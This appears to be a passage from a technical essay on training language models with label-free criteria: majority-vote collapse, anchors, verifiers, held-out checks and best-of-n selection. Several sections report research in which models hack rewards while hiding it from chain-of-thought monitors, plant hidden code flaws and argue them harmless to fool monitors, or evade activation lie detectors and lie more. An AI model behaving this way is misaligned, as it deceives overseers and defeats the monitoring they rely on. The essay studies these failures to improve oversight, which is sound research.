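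When all the rules were mixed together from the start, the speaker began sending nearly the same message for every rule. The executor then learned to ignore the message, so the speaker had no reward for changing it. Capone tested the pair on three-step rules that were not in the training data, and they produced the correct grid only 2.3% of the time.

Capone then added a term that favours messages that depend on what the speaker sees. With $p$ for the speaker's probabilities over the symbols in one episode and $\bar p$ for their average over many episodes, the term is proportional to

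$$H(\bar p)-\overline{H(p)}.$$

The first part measures how varied the symbols are overall, and the second how random they are within an episode. Suppose there are only two symbols. A speaker that always sends the same symbol gets 0 − 0 = 0 bits, and a speaker that picks at random gets 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A speaker that reliably sends one symbol for half the rules and the other for the rest gets 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

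With this term, success on the new rules rose to 15.0%, close to the 15.8% that Capone got by teaching single steps before combinations. Another change to the reward added variety without information. It roughly doubled the number of different messages for the thirty basic operations, but success on new rules was only 1.9%. Across 50 runs, success closely followed how often a message identified its rule (rank correlation 0.92).

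In a small pilot with two copies of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the messages collapsed in every run without the term and stayed informative in seven of eight evaluated checkpoints with it. Those checkpoints solved 6% to 8% of new rules, compared with 1.3% for a control.

The speaker could have satisfied the information term alone with messages about the colours of the first grid. It sent messages about the rule because of the executor's reward, which could only be computed with the correct output grids. The information term therefore prevented an empty solution, but the speaker learned what to communicate from an answer key.

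### Staying near the starting model

An anchor leaves the score alone and makes it costly to reach an empty solution. The odds formula for majority voting extends to any fixed reward:

$$\text{odds after training}=\text{odds before training}\times e^{\Delta r/\beta},$$

where $\Delta r$ is how much more reward the empty solution earns than the alternatives, and $\beta$ is again the strength of the anchor. Suppose ordinary responses earn 0.6, empty ones earn 1, and the starting model gives an empty response with odds of one in a million. The result is very sensitive to $\beta$:

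| $\beta$ | Multiplier | Share of empty responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 0.005% |
| 0.04 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.03 | 620,000 | 38% |
| 0.02 | 490 million | 99.8% |

Shafayat and colleagues used a weight of 0.001, which would make the multiplier about $10^{174}$ at the optimum, although training for a limited number of steps doesn't reach that optimum.

The outside information here is how probable each response was under the starting model. An anchor therefore works well against bizarre solutions but much less well against ordinary mistakes. A common misconception that starts with odds of one in ten and has the same reward advantage reaches 85% even at $\beta=0.1$. The anchor also holds back good responses that start out rare. A correct proof with initial odds of one in a million would also reach only 0.005%, so an anchor strong enough to be safe can prevent the improvement that training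 was meant to produce.

These figures all assume that each response's reward is fixed, but under majority voting the reward changes when the majority answer changes. Suppose the right answer to a problem starts with a 50% share and "0" with 0.01%. At $\beta=0.1$, the anchored optimum multiplies the majority answer's weight by about 22,000. While the right answer leads, the optimum gives it almost the entire share. But if training on other problems makes "0" the majority for a while, "0" earns the reward instead. Its weight becomes 2.2, against about 1 for all other answers together, so the new optimum gives it 69% and it remains the majority. Both outcomes are possible even with the anchor still set to the original model, and which one occurs depends on the course of training.

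An anchor protects even less when its reference model is also updated, as in the derivation by He and colleagues. In the table's example with $\beta=0.1$, four full updates would raise the share of empty responses from one in a million to 90%.

Very large errors in the reward create a separate problem, because a model can gain a lot from them while staying close to its starting distribution. Suppose that a response with a mistaken reward of $R$ has a starting probability of $1/R^2$. Moving 1% of the model's probability to responses with a reward of 1,000 raises the average reward by 10, at a divergence of about 0.08. Moving just 0.01% to responses with a reward of a million raises it by 100, at a divergence of about 0.002. Larger errors therefore allow more gain for less divergence, and no value of $\beta$ is high enough to prevent this. If large errors were exponentially rare, the divergence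 would grow roughly in step with the gain, and a high enough $\beta$ could make the penalty outweigh the gain.

In this case, 99.99% of the model's responses are unchanged, but the average reward makes it look as if the model has improved hugely. Consistency scores avoid this problem because they have a maximum, but a reward that adds up the model's certainty over every token has no maximum, because responses can get longer.

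### The consensus trap

Another repair is to have something other than the vote judge the answers. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) first measured how majority voting fails in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The majority answer was right on about 70% of problems throughout training. At first, about 95% of the individual rewards were still correct, because many wrong answers differed from the majority. If the majority answer is 40 and the right one is 25, a sampled answer of 45 correctly gets no reward. As the samples became more alike, fewer of the wrong answers differed from the majority, and the share of correct rewards fell to about 80%. Pan and colleagues call this the *consensus trap*.

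In CoVerRL, the model that solves the problems also acts as a verifier. It reads up to eight of the solutions that reached the majority answer, and training skips the problem unless the verifier accepts most of them. To train the verifier without an answer key, CoVerRL rewards it for accepting solutions with the majority answer and rejecting solutions with the rarest answer. The model also learns to revise solutions it has rejected.

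The table shows average accuracy on three sets of maths problems and one of science questions:

| Model | Untrained | Majority vote | CoVerRL, first answer | CoVerRL, after checking and revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4% | 33.1% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8% | 30.0% | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7% | 41.1% | 43.8% | 45.8% |

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of correct training answers rose from 75% to 88%, and more than 90% of the rewards stayed correct. Simply skipping problems with a weak majority helped at first, but the benefit vanished once the model gave consistent answers to nearly every problem.

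CoVerRL's verifier can learn to correct the majority vote even though the vote is its only source of labels. On any problem where the majority is wrong, the verifier is trained to approve the mistake. But most majorities are right, and what the verifier learns about sound reasoning on those problems can carry over to the others. The Llama model's score on a separate test of judging maths solutions rose from 58.6 to 70.0 after training, which supports this explanation. When Pan and colleagues left the verifier untrained, the results were no better than with majority voting.

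The verifier still missed about half of the wrong solutions at the end of training. In a variant without equal numbers of accepted and rejected examples, it learned to reject almost everything, and the model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. When Pan and colleagues removed the verifier's reasoning, its verdicts shrank within 100 steps to bare statements such as "The answer is correct".

CoVerRL therefore removes some stable wrong answers, but keeps those that the same model accepts. The runs also lasted only two passes through MATH, and Shafayat and colleagues' model took more than two passes to collapse on those problems. CoVerRL clearly slows the decline, but longer runs are needed to find out whether it prevents collapse.

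### A different model as the scorer

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) uses a scorer that training can't change. A separate model assigns each response a probability, and more probable responses get a higher reward. This also works for open-ended requests, where there is no final answer to vote on.

They trained small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and asked two larger models to compare the results with the starting versions. The trained versions won between 52.5% and 71.4% of the comparisons, counting ties as half. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the choice of scorer made a clear difference:

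| Scorer | Wins against the untrained model |
|---|---|
| A network with random parameters | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B itself | 63.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, from another family | 70.0% |

Even a meaningless scorer gave some improvement, so only the gain beyond 55.8% is evidence that the scorer's judgment matters. Larger scorers generally did better, but a larger Qwen model was no better than a small one.

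Because the scorer is frozen, the reward for each response stays fixed and the anchor calculation applies again. The model also can't raise its score by agreeing with itself, but it can do so by writing whatever text the scorer predicts best. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that a model might drift towards the scorer's style or a narrow set of outputs. They saw neither, but they didn't test long training runs. Their reward pulls the model towards the scorer's distribution of text, so the outside information is whatever the scorer learned in training, including misconceptions.

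Errors that both models share are the main weakness of this approach. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a separate scorer rejects 20 of the 30 wrong answers but shares the other 10 mistakes. If training corrects the 20 rejected answers, the model is 90% accurate and the scorer approves every answer, including the 10 wrong ones. A developer who assumed that the scorer still detected two-thirds of errors would wrongly conclude that hardly any were left.

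*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) assumes that models' reports are independent once the truth is known, because the models run separately. Separate runs stop the models from copying each other during the test, but two models that learned the same misconception from the same web pages will still repeat it. Gorbett and Shirazi's comparison suggests that using models from different families helps. It doesn't measure how many errors the families share, and those shared errors limit what a second model can detect.

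### Checks that don't depend on a model

A program can check some answers without relying on any model's beliefs. Finding a formula whose derivative is a given function can be hard, but a computer can test a proposed formula by evaluating it at a few points. Running a program shows whether it passes its tests, and the proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. He and colleagues count such checks as unsupervised because nobody has to write the answers. They argue that these checks scale better than a model's confidence because a compiler doesn't become less reliable as the model improves.

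These checks rule out constant answers, stable mistakes and consistent fictions wherever they cover the whole question. But they bring in a great deal of outside information, because somebody has to define a correct answer precisely enough for a machine to test it. That definition amounts to an answer key in the form of a procedure.

Solutions can still pass the procedure without meeting its purpose. A program can contain the answers to its own tests, as in the reward hacking that Africa and Mani studied. A proof can be valid but prove the wrong statement. This second risk grows when models also translate ordinary problems into formal language, because Lean checks the proof but not the translation.

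To explore this approach, He and colleagues used a weaker kind of check. They trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on a number game called Countdown. Making 67 from 3, 8 and 25, for example, takes some searching, but checking that 3 × 25 − 8 = 67 takes only a moment. A few lines of code could check the solutions, but in this experiment each model judged its own in response to a separate prompt.

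Both models did much better than when rewarded for confidence. Around step 200, the 1.7-billion-parameter model began to exploit its own judgments, and the share of correct rewards fell. That share then recovered and settled above 50%, while true performance kept rising. So a model can learn from its own verdicts when checking is much easier than solving, even if many of those verdicts are wrong.

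The result depended on how well the model could follow the checking prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two prompts. A version already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, with accuracy rising from above 60% to over 80%. A program that did the arithmetic would have judged every answer correctly without needing a prompt.

Countdown was a good choice for the experiment because its answers are easy to check. Label-free tests first became attractive for problems whose answers can't be checked this way during training, such as valuing a chess position beyond human skill, forecasting an election or deciding on bail.

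## Does a criterion keep its value if it is used only to check the finished system?

A developer who can't repair a criterion can still keep it out of training and apply it only to the finished system. Training then doesn't favour systems that game the criterion, so passing should be about as good a sign of accuracy as it was when researchers first noticed that the two went together. Matt MacDermott, who came up with the story of Alice, Bob and the French speaker, made this argument in March 2025 about tests for unwanted aims in AI systems.

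### Discarding the systems that fail

Suppose a developer has a long list of training methods, and 10% of them produce good systems. A test passes 90% of good systems and 10% of bad ones. The developer picks a method at random, trains a system, discards it if it fails, and repeats until one passes. Out of every 100 systems, 9 of the 10 good ones and 9 of the 90 bad ones would pass, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being good. In terms of odds,

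$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}=\frac{0.9}{0.1}\cdot\frac{0.1}{0.9}=1.$$

The ratio of the two pass rates, called the *likelihood ratio*, is 9 here, so a pass multiplies the odds by 9. Only 18% of systems pass, so the developer needs five or six training runs on average to get one that passes.

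Suppose the developer instead trains against the test by adding a penalty for failing it. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to game, meaning that a small change to a bad system's parameters is enough to make it pass. Training will probably make that small change rather than the large one that would make the system good. Nearly every system then passes, and the chance that a passing system is good stays at about 10%. MacDermott notes that this 10% is a guess about how training behaves, while the 50% follows from the assumptions.

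The arithmetic holds whatever "good" means, so it applies when a good system is one that understands a subject and the check is a threshold on a consistency score. The assumption about gaming is also realistic for such scores, since Shafayat and colleagues' model reached full agreement by answering "1" to everything.

A likelihood ratio of 9 is generous, though. MacDermott also considers a case where 1% of systems are good and good ones are only twice as likely to pass. The odds then go from 1:99 to 2:99, so a system that passes has about a 2% chance of being good. Several weak tests could make up for this if their errors were independent. Seven tests that each doubled the odds would bring them to 128:99, a 56% chance. If all seven made the same errors, passing all of them would be no stronger evidence than passing one.

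### Where the 50% can go wrong

The calculation assumes that methods succeed or fail independently. A commenter on MacDermott's essay objected that they probably succeed or fail together, because either the problem is easy and many work, or it is hard and almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every method works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first system passes, it still has a 50% chance of being good. But a developer who keeps trying methods until a system passes will eventually get a pass whether or not the methods work, so this strategy has only a 10% chance of ending with a good system.

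Each failure is evidence against all the methods. After one failure, a system that passes has a 10% chance of being good, and after two failures the chance is 1.2%. MacDermott agreed that discarding failures helps only when some methods work and others don't.

The pass rates also have to hold for the systems that the developer's methods produce. Suppose 10 of the 90 bad systems have collapsed to a constant answer and always pass the test, which is a consistency check. Then 9 good systems, 8 ordinary bad ones and 10 collapsed ones pass, and the chance that a passing system is good falls from 50% to 33%. If all 90 bad systems have collapsed, the chance falls to 9%, slightly below the 10% chance for an untested system. A pass is then weak evidence against understanding, because good systems sometimes contradict themselves, as the chess engine Leela did, while collapsed ones never do.

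### When training on the test can be the better choice

A reply to MacDermott's essay points out that training affects both factors in the formula. Training on a test usually lowers its likelihood ratio but may also raise the share of good systems, and the result depends on the product of the two. Suppose training makes the test worthless, lowering its likelihood ratio from 9 to 1, but raises the share of good systems from 10% to 60%. The developer then has a 60% chance of a good system after one run. Using the test only to discard failures would give a 50% chance and take five or six runs.

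The number of runs matters because a developer may be willing to throw away only a few systems that cost billions of dollars each. If the developer can afford only one run, then under MacDermott's numbers there is an 82% chance that the system fails the test, with no replacement.

The reply adds that a test may be harder to game early in training, when the model is weaker. Shafayat and colleagues' experiment with majority-vote training partly supports this, since their model improved before it collapsed. But they needed a small answer key to know when to stop training. Training on a criterion can therefore be worthwhile as long as the developer has another way to check the result.

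### Do different tests fail together?

One compromise is to train on some tests and hold others back. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* considers this for *monitors*, programs that check a model's answers, activations or chain of thought (CoT, the reasoning it writes before answering) for misbehaviour. The essay argues that a held-out test is useful to the extent that it catches faults the training tests miss, so its value depends on how closely its errors are related to theirs.

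The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gives an example with probes. If a developer trains a model against one frozen probe, the model may learn to move the relevant information to where that probe doesn't read it, but a new probe trained afterwards can probably still find it. If the developer retrains the probe every 100 steps, the probe soon finds the information again after each move, and the model may end up with no representation that any simple probe can read. Nanda expects the retrained probe to be a more effective training tool, but it leaves less for a later check to find.

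Bronson Schoen, another safety researcher, replied that the order of causes matters, because a model's internal computation produces its reasoning, which in turn leads to its behaviour. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the reasoning or the activations behind it, but one who trains on activations has no earlier stage to check. If the bad behaviour then disappears, the model may have learned to hide it. Nanda answered that there are many ways to read a model's internals, and one may keep working when another fails. Neither thinks theory can settle this, and Schoen worries that in practice companies will use a method until someone proves that it hides faults.

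The essay describes some fairly encouraging experiments. Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to put hidden flaws in code without a monitor noticing. The model used its reasoning to devise subtler flaws when facing a monitor that saw only the code, and to argue that the flaws were harmless when facing a monitor that also saw the reasoning. Reasoning no longer helped the model when both monitors were used together.

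The research organisation FAR trained models against lie detectors that read activations. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained on their own newly generated answers learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, or when they were strongly anchored to the original model.

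This probably doesn't carry over to label-free criteria. A lie detector that catches most lies can make honesty the easiest way to score well. But a consistency score gives full marks to a model that always gives the same answer, so making the score more sensitive to contradictions doesn't make understanding an easier way to score well than repeating that answer. Holding back a different kind of criterion for the final check would help more.

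### Forecasters that agree with themselves

The closest direct comparison between observing a label-free criterion and optimising it comes from forecasting. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked a range of language models for the probabilities of events in mid-2024. They tested the answers against ten rules of logic and probability, and measured each violation by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from it.

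For example, a forecaster might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and everyone else combined a 70% chance. A trader who bets against these forecasts in the best way will move them to about 40% and 60% and make a profit of 0.04 whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation.

They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

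Less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the set of questions and how violations were measured. The single rule that best predicted accuracy was that the chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance of both, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.92. The negation rule was unreliable, with a correlation of at least 0.60 on questions from prediction markets but a slightly negative one on questions written from news articles. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the overall correlation to stronger models being better at both consistency and forecasting.

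They then tried to make GPT-4o mini a better forecaster by making it more consistent. Their program asked the model a question and a related one, such as its negation, calculated where the trader would move the two forecasts, and returned the corrected forecast, repeating this for up to four rounds. This changes the model's answers but not its parameters, so it is a milder form of optimisation than training. The table shows the results after four rounds on the news questions. The figures for the other rules are averages of the violation sizes that Paleka and colleagues report. Before any correction, the Brier score was 0.185.

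| Rule enforced | Share of tests that broke this rule | Average violation of the other rules | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% → 9% | Up 75% | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | Down 11% | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43% → 6%, 27% → 2% | Up 24% | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 27% → 20% | Down 41% | 0.173 |

The expected-evidence rule requires a forecast to equal the weighted average of two others, one that assumes a second event happens and one that assumes it doesn't, with each weighted by how likely its assumption is.

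Enforcing the negation rule removed about four-fifths of its violations but made the forecasts less accurate. Enforcing the paraphrase or expected-evidence rule made them somewhat more accurate. Paleka and colleagues concluded that greater consistency didn't reliably improve accuracy, and warned that a model trained for consistency could "Goodhart" the measure.

Enforcing negation can do harm by pushing forecasts towards 50%. A model that tends to say yes might give 80% to both a question and its negation, and the correction would then change both to 50%. As Paleka and colleagues note, a forecaster who says 50% to everything satisfies the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence rules. But this forecaster breaks the rule about A and B, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. When the program enforced negation, the average violation of that rule doubled. A drift towards 50% would explain both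 this and the worse Brier score, though the results don't prove that it happened.

In all four cases, the average violation of the rules that the program didn't enforce moved in the same direction as the Brier score. A developer who had used those rules as a held-out check could have told the helpful corrections from the harmful ones before any outcomes were known. The sample is small, with only one model, and two of the four cases involved negation.

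The choice of held-out rule also mattered. Enforcing the negation rule made the forecasts worse, yet violations of the paraphrase rule fell from 27% to 17%, so a developer who checked only paraphrases would have been reassured. But violations of the rule that "A and B" can't be more likely than A alone, or less likely than the separate forecasts for A and B allow, rose from 20% to 65%.

Paleka and colleagues suggest training against an adversary that looks for the rules and questions on which a forecaster is most likely to contradict itself. That would be harder to game than a fixed list. But Nanda's point about retrained probes applies here too, because the adversary would use up checks that the developer could have saved for testing the finished system.

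Newer work has confirmed that perfect consistency can go with either better or worse forecasts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, started from a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to news searches and tested several ways of reconciling its answers to related questions:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of rules that probabilities must sum to 1 |
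|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten runs of the forecaster | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a model on outcomes and consistency | −9.3% | −86% |

Two of these methods left no violations, yet one improved the forecasts and the other made them worse. The best method left some violations. It was trained to be consistent, to be accurate on questions with known outcomes, and to stay close to the original forecasts, so it relied partly on labels.

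Averaging ten runs reduced noise, which made the forecasts more accurate and more consistent without enforcing any rule. Enforcing paraphrase may have helped GPT-4o mini for the same reason, since that correction averages the forecasts for two wordings of the same question. If so, some of the relationship between consistency and accuracy comes from noise, and that part will disappear once a forecaster has little noise left to remove.

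### How a check becomes a target without anyone deciding it

MacDermott's imaginary developer discards a failed system and picks another method without asking why the system failed. The reply to the essay recommends learning from failures instead, as real developers do. Suppose a developer takes the 100 systems from MacDermott's example and adjusts each one that fails until it passes, which amounts to training on the test by hand. If a quarter of the 81 bad systems that failed become good and the rest only have their faults hidden, the number of good systems rises from 10 to about 30. But all 100 systems now pass, so a pass indicates about a 30% chance of being good rather than 50%. Picking the highest score from many candidates can also weaken a test, even if nobody adjusts anything.

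A check can also share data or errors with the training reward. If a developer trains on majority votes and then measures agreement on the same questions, the score mostly reflects the training, which raises agreement whether or not the majority is right. Testing on new questions avoids this problem but does not remove shared errors. A model that has learned to answer "1" to everything will also agree with itself on new questions and on paraphrases. Agreement between paraphrases is therefore a weak check on a model trained for agreement between samples.

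Finally, a check can leak into training by accident. The best-measured example involves a different kind of check, in which developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour rather than test for agreement. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. The run was small and no production model came from it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

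These figures show how misleading the diagnostic had become. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as those features, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned 80 of the 126, compared with 89 of the original 100. Someone who counted only the mentions would report that hacking had fallen by 10% when it had risen by 26%. In a comparable run in which the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in how often it mentioned them.

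Pressure on reasoning may not always have this effect. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, it depends on whether the pressure conflicts with the reward for the final answer. If a hack still earns a high reward but mentioning it is penalised, the model learns to hack without mentioning it. A reward for writing clearly doesn't create this conflict. In their experiments, conflicting rewards made reasoning less useful for monitoring. The same can happen with label-free criteria whenever the training reward favours something that an honest answer to the check would reveal.

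In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. However, it does use what the monitors find to close loopholes in its training tasks. This is sensible, but it means the monitors influence training indirectly. Mowshowitz thinks companies' current practices haven't applied enough pressure to damage this kind of monitoring much, but lists indirect pressure among the possible reasons it is becoming harder.

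A developer who means to keep a check out of training can still train on it by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought in Claude Mythos's training to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed a much smaller number in Opus 4.6. A developer who doesn't know about such exposure will trust the check too much, although exposure doesn't prove that the models learned to hide anything. Keeping a record of everything that the reward program reads is a simple precaution.

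### Train on one criterion and watch the others

Anyone with a modest computing budget can test whether a held-out criterion remains useful after a system is trained on another one. The experiment needs a subject with an answer key, which is used only to measure accuracy, not to train the system.

The experimenter first chooses several criteria, each of which a different empty solution would satisfy. For maths problems, these could be agreement between samples, agreement between paraphrases, agreement after subtracting what different questions share, and a compression score on recent text that people wrote. Before any training, the experimenter measures how well each criterion tracks accuracy across a range of models. The experimenter then trains a separate set of copies of one model on each criterion, saves checkpoints, and records the score on every criterion and the true accuracy at each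 checkpoint.

A correlation between a criterion and accuracy across the checkpoints of one run can mislead, because almost everything about a model changes during training. Two quantities that both rise for 500 steps will correlate even if they are unrelated. It is safer to compare different runs at the same step and to check whether the criterion falls when accuracy does. Useful controls include runs trained on the true answers, which show how the criteria behave when a model really improves, and runs trained on random rewards, which show how they behave when the reward contains no information.

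The most useful result is the likelihood ratio from MacDermott's formula, measured before and after training. Suppose a held-out check at first passes 90% of accurate models and 10% of inaccurate ones. After models are trained on a different criterion, the check still passes 90% of the accurate ones but now passes 60% of the inaccurate ones, so its likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1.5. If 10% of the trained models are accurate, a pass raises the probability that a model is accurate to 14% instead of 50%. The developer would learn that the two criteria share most of their errors, and could look for a third criterion that doesn't share them.

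Groups that have already run majority-vote training could do much of this with the checkpoints they saved. When a model collapses to a constant answer, agreement between paraphrases should stay high, and agreement after subtracting the shared part should fall to zero. The results are harder to predict when a model collapses to a salient feature or a common misconception, which is also when a developer would most need a working check.

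Developers want these checks for questions without an answer key, but the experiment has to use questions that have one. Canavan and colleagues' results show how badly methods that succeed on school maths can do elsewhere. Forecasting offers a partial way around this, because the answers eventually become known. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on events that will resolve by 2028. A developer could train a forecaster on some of the consistency rules today and record its results on the rest. Once the outcomes are known, the developer could see which of the held-out rules had still tracked accuracy on questions that nobody could have answered at the time.

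## How much choosing between candidates can a criterion bear?

A developer who has trained several systems usually wants the best one, not just one that passes a check. The simplest way to choose is *best-of-n*, which scores n candidates (systems or answers) and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n puts more optimization pressure on the criterion.

To measure it, rank everything the developer's method could produce by score, and let $u$ be a candidate's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A random candidate is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking. The best of n has probability density $nu^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ candidates must all rank below it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is

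$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The *nat*, the unit used with natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits. Choosing the best of 10 candidates amounts to 1.4 nats, the best of 100 to 3.6, and the best of 1,000 to 5.9.

If candidates can tie, the formula gives only an upper limit. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares it with the exact divergence in examples where the latter levels off. For instance, if a model has only two equally likely answers, always picking the better one gives a divergence of log 2, or about 0.7 nats, and extra samples can't increase it further.

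### One bad candidate in a hundred

Suppose scores and true quality both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.7. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates will, on average, score 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but its quality will be only about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean (0.7 × 2.5), and the rest of its score is luck. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

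This is only regressional Goodhart, so more candidates always help a little. Even a perfect criterion couldn't do much better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a selection of $K$ nats can't raise the average by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For the best of 100 candidates, that limit is 2.7 standard deviations.

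Now suppose that 1% of the candidates have collapsed to a constant answer and get the highest possible score. One of them wins whenever at least one is present, which has a probability of $1-0.99^n$. The last column below assumes that a collapsed candidate is 3 standard deviations worse than average:

| Candidates | Nats | Expected quality if none can collapse | Chance that the winner has collapsed | Expected quality if 1% have collapsed |
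|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 10% | 0.7 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 63% | −1.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.3 | Almost 100% | −3.0 |

In this example the best number of candidates is nine. A developer who scores 100 does much worse than one who picks at random.

The criterion would still look good in a survey of ordinary candidates, because adding the collapsed 1% lowers the rank correlation between score and quality only from 0.68 to 0.63.

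### Taking the first candidate that is good enough

A developer can avoid much of this risk by setting a threshold beforehand and accepting the first candidate that passes. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates have collapsed, and that the top 10% of ordinary candidates and every collapsed one would pass. Then 99 ordinary candidates and 10 collapsed ones would pass, so an accepted candidate has about a 9% chance of having collapsed. If the candidates are independent, as in MacDermott's argument about discarding failures, this chance is the same whether the developer accepts the third candidate or the fiftieth.

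The developer tries about nine candidates on average, and the expected quality is 0.8, slightly better than the 0.7 from taking the best of nine. If the developer has already scored 100 candidates, picking at random among those that pass keeps the risk at about 9%, while picking the highest scorer raises it back to 63%.

The threshold has to be moderate, because if only the top 1% of ordinary candidates pass, half of the accepted candidates will have collapsed. A developer who raises the threshold after seeing some high scores is also back to looking for the highest score.

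A compromise called *soft best-of-n* picks candidates at random but favours high scores, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$ for a score $s$. With a large $\lambda$, it nearly always picks the highest-scoring candidate, and with $\lambda=0$ it ignores the scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this on AI models that control robots, with 75 candidates at a time. The method helped only modestly, because no single $\lambda$ was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error.

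### Why the danger is hard to see in advance

Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of candidates at position $u$ in the ranking. The expected quality of the best of n is then

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,nu^{n-1}\,du.$$

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Whether or Where?* to work out when adding candidates does harm. More candidates never hurt if $Q$ rises all the way to the top of the ranking, but if $Q$ rises and then falls, a single number of candidates is best. The best of n depends mostly on the top 1/n of the ranking, so a fault confined to the top 1% has little effect until n is fairly close to 100. Gui and colleagues conclude that a test on a finite pool of candidates can't show that a larger pool would be safe.

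They also show how the outcome depends on the criterion's errors when quality has a maximum. If the errors are independent of quality and follow a bell curve, selection keeps improving the result. If they are independent of quality but very large errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, extreme scores eventually carry no information about quality, and the result falls back to the average of unselected candidates. If the errors are largest for the worst candidates, even bell-curve errors can make selection worse than picking at random. This last case is the closest to a collapsed model, whose score is most wrong where its quality is lowest.

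Gui and colleagues looked at 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers to each question. In six combinations, all on the same set of programming problems, answers with scores in the top eighth were worse than average. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy was highest with two candidates and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three others lowered accuracy as soon as there was more than one candidate, the worst of them by 17.1 points.

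Failures were rare, at least with up to 32 candidates and reward models trained on labelled comparisons, but finding them required correct answers. A warning sign based only on the spread of the scores did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.355. The ordinary accuracy of the reward model's rankings predicted failures about as well as the new measure did, but it also requires labels.

### Over-optimisation by selection and by training

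Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of this effect with GPT-3 models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They couldn't afford enough human judgments, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised responses against a proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning (training on the reward), and recorded the gold model's score.

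In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the divergence in nats, two formulas described the results well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

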